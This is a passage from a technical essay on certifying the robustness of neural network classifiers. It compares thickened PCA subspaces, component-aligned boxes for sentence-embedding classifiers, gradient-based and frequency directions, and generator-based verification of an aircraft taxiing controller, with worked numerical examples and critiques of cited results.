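The theorem of Hong and colleagues offers another way to understand the certified region. It requires some noise in every direction, so it does not apply directly to noise within a k-dimensional subspace. However, a projected network's output does not depend on the discarded directions, so we can add noise of any strength there without affecting the class probabilities. Stronger noise lengthens the certified ellipsoid in those directions, and in the limit the ellipsoid becomes the region that Pfrommer and colleagues describe. The theorem also allows different noise levels among the kept components,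 which could suit images better because the first few coefficients vary much more than the rest.

*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) instead reduces the dimension by splitting each image into two smaller ones and smoothing both, to try to certify a larger ball in the original space. According to its analysis, the largest radius that ordinary smoothing can certify shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the input dimension, while the largest radius for dual smoothing shrinks like 1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂, where n₁ and n₂ are the dimensions of the two parts. When the parts are equal, the second limit is 2.8 times as large as the first.

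*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) adds noise only to the traffic features that an attacker can control directly. The classifier still uses the other features, so the guarantee, much like a restricted verification query, covers only changes to the controllable ones. This is reasonable if attackers cannot alter the rest. When PCA is applied to images, however, an attacker who can edit the pixels can also change the image along the discarded directions.

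## Verifying larger or curved sets around the data

Verifying a projected or smoothed classifier covers the discarded directions because its output doesn't depend on them. To cover more inputs without changing the network, we have to change the set of inputs in the query. We can thicken the subspace, use a box with a different width along each component, choose directions other than the principal components, or replace the flat subspace with a curved surface that follows the data.

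### Thickening the subspace

A thickened restricted set consists of the inputs

x + Pₖw + r, with |wⱼ| ≤ δ and |rᵢ| ≤ τ.

The coefficients w can move the image a long way along the leading components, while r can change every pixel by up to a small amount τ. Each point of the flat set gets its own τ-box, so the thickened set has positive volume. One of these boxes is centred on x, so any proof also establishes τ-robustness at x, and no proof is possible if x has an adversarial example within τ.

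A τ as small as 1/510, a sixteenth of the usual ε = 8/255, is useful because the proof then also covers every storable image we can get by rounding a point of the flat set.

We need a much larger τ to thicken M, the subspace through the mean, enough to contain real images. Reconstructing a CIFAR-10 image from 620 components typically changed a coordinate by 0.025. If these changes followed a normal distribution, the largest of the 3,072 would be about 0.09, so τ would have to be roughly three times 8/255. Giving each pixel its own limit, based on its largest residual in the dataset, would help on MNIST, where the limit for a pixel that is always black would be zero.

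Bound propagation handles the thickened set with little change. Take a neuron in the first layer with weight vector a. The term aᵀPₖw is at most δ‖Pₖᵀa‖₁ in absolute value, and aᵀr is at most τ‖a‖₁, so the neuron's input stays within

δ‖Pₖᵀa‖₁ + τ‖a‖₁

of its value at x. Suppose the only component is (1, 1)/√2. A neuron that computes x₁ − x₂ is constant on the flat set, but on the thickened set it can vary by 2τ in either direction, so its sign may become uncertain. The later layers work as before.

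Koller and colleagues add an interval to a zonotope by appending one column per coordinate to the generator matrix. With six principal components of MNIST, this gives 6 + 784 = 790 columns, slightly more than the 784 that an ordinary ε-box needs, so the restriction to principal components no longer makes the matrices smaller.

Exact verification becomes high-dimensional again because r has n free coordinates, so the worst-case results on input dimension apply with n in place of k. As a compromise, we can split only the ranges of the k coefficients and use bound propagation to handle r. As the pieces shrink, each one approaches a single τ-box, so enough splitting will verify the whole set if the bounds are tight enough to verify every τ-box centred on the flat set. If the bounds are too loose for even one of these boxes, further splitting will not help. Dividing each coefficient's range into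 100 parts gives 10,000 pieces for k = 2 and 10¹² for k = 6.

### From a margin to a tolerance

Instead of adding r to the query, we can extend a proof from the flat set to the thickened set by applying the earlier argument about margins and slopes with a limit on each coordinate. Suppose the score is at least m on the flat set and has a Lipschitz constant L, meaning that changing each coordinate by at most t changes the score by at most Lt. Then the score on the thickened set is at least m − Lτ, which is positive if τ < m/L.

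The value of L depends on which residuals we allow. In the three-input example, the score was x₁ + x₂ − 10·max(0, x₃) and the margin on the line was 1.4. For changes along the discarded directions, L was 10 and the proof extended to x₃ below 0.14. If r can change all three coordinates, L is 12, the sum of the absolute slopes, and τ must be below 1.4/12, or about 0.117.

For a larger network, we can compute an upper bound on L from the weights. A ReLU's output never changes by more than its input, so we can replace every weight by its absolute value, multiply the weight matrices together and add up the entries of the resulting row. We can write the example as a ReLU network with the neurons max(0, x₁ + x₂), max(0, −x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₃), and output weights 1, −1 and −10. The product is (2, 2, 10), so the bound is 14 instead of 12. The bound is too high because it includes the first two neurons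 as if both could be active at once.

If r lies only in the discarded directions, we can first subtract W₁PₖPₖᵀ from the first weight matrix W₁. This removes the weights of the first two neurons and gives the correct slope of 10.

This takes very little computation, but in a deep network the overestimates multiply from layer to layer. The bound also includes neurons that are inactive near x. I expect m/L to be too small to be useful for most deep classifiers, although it could work well for networks trained to have small slopes.

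Backeman, Jelačić and colleagues, in *Abstraction-based Reduction of Input Size for Neural Networks*, describe a tighter way to account for missing inputs. Their method removes an input from a network with one output and produces a smaller network whose output is never higher than the original:

1. Starting from the output, label each neuron by whether raising its value raises or lowers the output. If a neuron does both, replace it with two copies and divide its outgoing weights between them so that each copy has only one effect.
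2. Split the input to be removed into two copies in the same way.
3. Fix the copy that raises the output at the input's minimum and the other copy at its maximum. Add the resulting constants to the first layer.

Swapping the minimum and maximum in step 3 gives a network whose output is never lower than the original's. If a verifier proves that these two networks never differ by more than T, the removed input cannot change the output by more than T. The removed input can then be ignored if the margin is above T.

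Backeman and colleagues remove original inputs and contrast this with principal component analysis, which mixes them, but the two methods seem compatible. We could rewrite the network so that its inputs are all n principal component coefficients, then remove the last n − k. The resulting lower network would have only k input dimensions, but a proof for it would cover the whole range of the discarded coefficients.

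In the three-input example, suppose x₃ lies between −0.1 and 0.1. Raising it can only lower the score, so we fix it at 0.1. This leaves x₁ + x₂ − 1, which is at least 0.4 on the line, and the proof succeeds. With a range of ±0.3, the lower network's minimum is −1.6, so the proof correctly fails.

The method loses precision when an input has mixed effects, because it can fix the input's two copies at opposite extremes. For instance, max(0, x) − max(0, x) is always zero, but for x between 0 and 10, the lower network returns −10. Many errors like this could add up if hundreds of coefficients were removed. Backeman and colleagues tested the method only on a small scale.

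### Boxes aligned with the components

We can also keep all n principal components and give each coefficient its own range, |wⱼ| ≤ δⱼ. Setting δⱼ to zero for every j above k gives the flat restricted set. If those δⱼ are instead small but positive, the set is a box with volume in all n dimensions that still allows larger changes along the leading components.

Such a box can fit the data much more closely than one aligned with the original coordinates. The four points in the first worked example had mean (4, 5), and relative to the mean they were (3, 1), (1, 3), (−1, −3) and (−3, −1). The smallest box around them in the original coordinates is a 6 × 6 square with area 36. In principal component coordinates, they are the corners of a rectangle with sides 4√2 and 2√2, which has area 16. The square's corner at (3, −3) is far from all the data, but a verifier using the square would have to prove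 the property there too.

*NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) uses boxes of this kind to verify sentence classifiers. One recognises questions about whether the user is talking to a machine (the R-U-A-Robot dataset), and another recognises medical questions. An existing language model first turns each sentence into a vector, called an embedding. A verifier could not handle that model, so the paper verifies only a small classifier, with layers of 128 and 2 neurons, that takes the embedding as input.

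They make several altered versions of a sentence, for example by deleting a word or adding a typing error, and embed them all. They then rotate the coordinates to match the directions in which the embeddings vary most, and take the smallest box that contains the sentence and its altered versions. For comparison, they also use boxes with the same width in every direction.

The classifier has only 30 inputs. *ANTONIO* (Casadio, Arnaboldi and colleagues, 2023) describes software that starts with embeddings of 384 coordinates, rotates them and then reduces them with principal component analysis. The complete classifier is therefore a projected network, and the boxes cover all the directions it can respond to. If the steps run in that order, the rotation doesn't change the result, because the analysis finds the same directions in rotated data. The boxes are still aligned with the principal components.

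The table shows the results for classifiers without robust training. ERAN is an incomplete verifier based on bound propagation. The last column gives the share of newly altered sentences whose embeddings fall inside at least one box.

| Dataset | Boxes | Average volume | Verified by ERAN | New sentences inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-U-A-Robot | One box for the whole class | 8 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0% | 50.9% |
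| R-U-A-Robot | ε = 0.05 | 10⁻³⁰ | 0% | 38.5% |
| R-U-A-Robot | Word changes | 1.3 × 10⁻³⁰ | 1.8% | 47.7% |
| R-U-A-Robot | ε = 0.005 | 10⁻⁶⁰ | 88.7% | 2.0% |
| Medical | One box for the whole class | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 0% | 37.1% |
| Medical | ε = 0.05 | 10⁻³⁰ | 5.0% | 28.5% |
| Medical | Rephrased sentences | 2 × 10⁻²⁸ | 50.1% | 28.7% |
| Medical | ε = 0.005 | 10⁻⁶⁰ | 97.9% | 0.1% |

The smallest boxes are easy to verify but contain almost no new sentences. Boxes built from altered sentences offer a better compromise. Marabou, a complete verifier, verified 11.7% of the word-change boxes, compared with 1.8% of the boxes with ε = 0.05. On the medical data, it verified 61.6% of the boxes built from rephrased sentences, compared with 38.0% of the ε = 0.05 boxes.

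Training the classifiers on the worst points that an attack found inside the boxes raised the first of these shares to 45.1% and the second to 82.2%. It reduced test accuracy by only about one percentage point. On the medical classifier trained this way, α,β-CROWN verified 88.4% of the boxes, while ERAN verified 57.4%.

Casadio and colleagues conclude that the shape of the boxes matters as well as their volume, since the word-change boxes have about the same average volume as those with ε = 0.05. I find this comparison weak because a few large boxes can dominate the average. In 30 dimensions, a box with sides 1.5 times as long has about 190,000 times the volume. Most of the word-change boxes could therefore be much smaller than average, which would also make them easier to verify. The paper's comparison of boxes with zonotopes is better evidence, because the verifier CORA proved 55.7% of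 queries on zonotopes around the rephrased sentences and only 29.1% on boxes around the same sentences.

They also take these results as evidence that the rotation works, but they rotate every box in their experiments, so they have no results for unrotated boxes to compare with.

The last column of the table overstates what the proofs cover, because it counts sentences in boxes that the verifier could not verify. For example, the single box around the whole class contains half of the new sentences, but its verified share is zero. Many of the new sentences should also fall inside the boxes because they are alterations of the same originals that the boxes are built around, made partly with the same methods.

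A verified box can also contain inputs that belong to another class. When Casadio and colleagues asked a language model to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?", it returned a question about whether the user enjoys conversation, not about the machine's identity. A box around both sentences might pass verification, which would guarantee that the network misclassifies the second.

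### Directions other than principal components

A principal component subspace keeps as much of the data's variance as possible, but we may care more about how the network responds to changes in the input, or what those changes mean. The restriction method works for any set of orthogonal unit directions, so we can choose them with either of these in mind.

To find the directions to which the network is most sensitive, we compute the gradient g of the score at many inputs and average the matrices ggᵀ. Each eigenvalue of this average matrix is the average squared slope of the score along the corresponding eigenvector, so we keep the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. This suits the margin argument, which requires the score to have a small slope along the discarded directions, regardless of how much the data varies along them.

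In the three-input example, suppose we sample inputs around the data so that x₃ is positive in half of them. The gradient is (1, 1, −10) in that half and (1, 1, 0) in the other. The leading eigenvector is about (0.10, 0.10, −0.99) and accounts for 98% of the squared slope, whereas the first principal component gives x₃ zero weight. The third eigenvector, (1, −1, 0)/√2, has an eigenvalue of zero, and the score does not change in that direction.

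We cannot use the discarded eigenvalues as a bound on L, because an average over a sample can miss steep slopes. We also have to recompute the directions whenever the network changes. Because the directions do not depend on how the data vary, moving along them may turn an image into something that looks like noise. I would use them mainly to look for counterexamples.

The lowest frequencies of a frequency basis, such as the discrete cosine transform, span a subspace of smooth patterns. This subspace does not depend on the dataset or the network, so we can use it for images from a new camera and compare results across classifiers. It keeps somewhat less of the variance than the same number of principal components. On MNIST and ImageNet, where Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found the decision boundary closest along low frequencies, it should also contain many of the most harmful changes, though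 this is less likely on CIFAR-10.

We can also choose directions that correspond to meaningful changes in the image. Huang and colleagues let the user specify a family of manipulations, such as scratches or changes in lighting or camera angle, that should leave the class unchanged. Some of these move the image along a straight line in the space of images. Adding the same amount to every pixel makes an image brighter, and increasing every pixel's distance from mid-grey by the same factor increases the contrast. The subspace through x spanned by these two directions has k = 2, and a proof on it is easy to explain to someone unfamiliar with principal components. However, turning the camera moves the image along a curve, which no low-dimensional flat subspace contains.

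### Generative models

The principal component decoder is an affine function that turns k coefficients into an image. We can replace it with a generator, a network G that turns a few latent inputs z into an image. If G is a ReLU network, so is f(G(z)), and a standard verifier can analyse it over a box of latent inputs. The images G(z) form flat pieces joined at angles, so they can follow a curve.

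A row of 100 pixels with one white pixel shows how much this can save. The intrinsic dimension is 1, but keeping 90% of the variance took 90 principal components. Let pixel i have the value

max(0, z − i + 1) − 2·max(0, z − i) + max(0, z − i − 1).

This is 1 at z = i and falls to zero at i − 1 and i + 1. The generator therefore produces a row with exactly one white pixel when z is a whole number, and divides the brightness between two neighbouring pixels when z is between whole numbers. As z goes from 1 to 100, the generator produces all 100 images and the gradual transitions between them, so a verifier can check the classifier on all of them with a single input dimension.

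For photographs, researchers have to learn the generator from data. *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2020) verifies networks on line segments between the latent encodings of two images that share some attributes. It computes provable bounds on the fraction of images generated along the segment that also have those attributes. If an attribute detector's output changes partway along, the generator may have stopped showing the attribute, or the detector may have made a mistake. Researchers can therefore verify the detector only by assuming that the generator is right, or the other way round.

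*Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) also uses latent segments. It adjusts the generator so that different latent directions change different properties of the image, independently and continuously. All versions of an image in which one property changes by up to a given amount then lie on a single segment.

### A taxiing aircraft

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) uses a generator to verify a network that steers an aircraft along a runway. The network takes an image from a camera on the wing, reduced to 8 × 16 pixels, and estimates the aircraft's distance p from the centre line and its heading error θ. The steering angle is then calculated as −0.74p − 0.44θ.

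The goal is to show that the aircraft stays on the runway, which depends on its position over time, so an ε-box around each image would not help much. The generator therefore takes p and θ as inputs, together with two latent variables for other differences between the images, such as whether a dash of the centre line is visible. Joining the generator to the steering network reduces the problem from 128 input dimensions to four.

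They trained the generator on 10,000 images from a flight simulator, covering 200 metres of one runway. Their first version was a convolutional network. Since most verifiers require simpler networks, they trained a ReLU network with four hidden layers of 256 neurons to imitate it.

The verification has three steps:

1. Divide the possible values of p and θ into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells.
2. For each cell, use branch and bound to find the lowest and highest steering angles over all generated images.
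3. Use the equations of motion to work out which cells the aircraft could reach next, and repeat.

The analysis proves that the aircraft stays on the runway if it starts anywhere on the runway with a reasonably small heading error. If it starts with a heading error below 10 degrees, it reaches a small region near the centre line within 16 seconds and remains there. The result is inconclusive for some positions near the edge when the aircraft points outwards.

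These guarantees hold only for images that the generator can produce. Katz and colleagues check how well it covers the real images by computing the distance from each training image to the closest generated image. A generator is unlikely to reproduce any real image exactly, but their final one came close. An alternative generator produced almost only images between the dashes of the centre line, so a proof based on it would not have covered most images with a visible dash.

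They also had to shrink the range of each latent variable from ±1 to ±0.8 because the generator often produced visibly flawed images near the edges of the wider range. This removes 36% of the latent square from the proof. They report that the change did not noticeably increase the distances to the training images, but it means they chose the verified set partly after seeing early results.

The proof does not require a perfect generator, because it only uses the range of steering angles in each cell. It also applies to a real image that the generator cannot produce, as long as the network's steering angle for that image is within the range for the aircraft's current cell. We could test this condition on recorded images, though only on a finite number of them. The condition could easily fail in rain or at night, which the training images did not include.

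*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* described joining a conditional generator to the controller as the state of the art for image-based controllers in 2024. It also noted that there was no established mathematical model of the range of real images a system might encounter. A generator provides a learned model instead, but the verifier cannot detect that model's mistakes.

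Verification can still be hard with few latent inputs. The generator adds layers, and we cannot merge it into the classifier's first layer as we could with the linear decoder. In a sufficiently deep network, verification is NP-hard even with one input.

### Choosing a set

| Method | Inputs covered | Cost | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thickened subspace | Large changes along k components and changes of up to τ in every pixel | Similar to an ε-box, or k-dimensional with a bound on L | None about the data |
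| Aligned box | Changes in all n directions, with a different limit for each | Similar to an ε-box | The chosen widths match the changes that matter |
| Other directions | A different flat set, still with zero volume if k < n | Similar to the original restricted query | The chosen directions include the important changes |
| Generative model | A curved surface with one dimension per latent input at most | Few input dimensions but a deeper network | The generator can produce the relevant real inputs |

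All four methods give sound proofs for the sets they describe. Their assumptions matter only when we apply a proof to inputs that the network will actually receive. I would choose the thickened subspace for a guarantee against small pixel changes, because its definition specifies exactly which changes it allows. A generator makes more sense when the property concerns something like the position of an aircraft, which is hard to express in pixels.

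We can also enlarge the set a generator covers by adding a bounded perturbation r to each generated image and verifying f(G(z) + r) with |rᵢ| ≤ τ. Katz and colleagues suggest adding noise in this way as future work. If τ were at least the largest pixel difference between a real image and its closest generated image, the verified set would contain that real image. But r has one coordinate per pixel, so the query would again have more than 128 input dimensions, even for these very small images.
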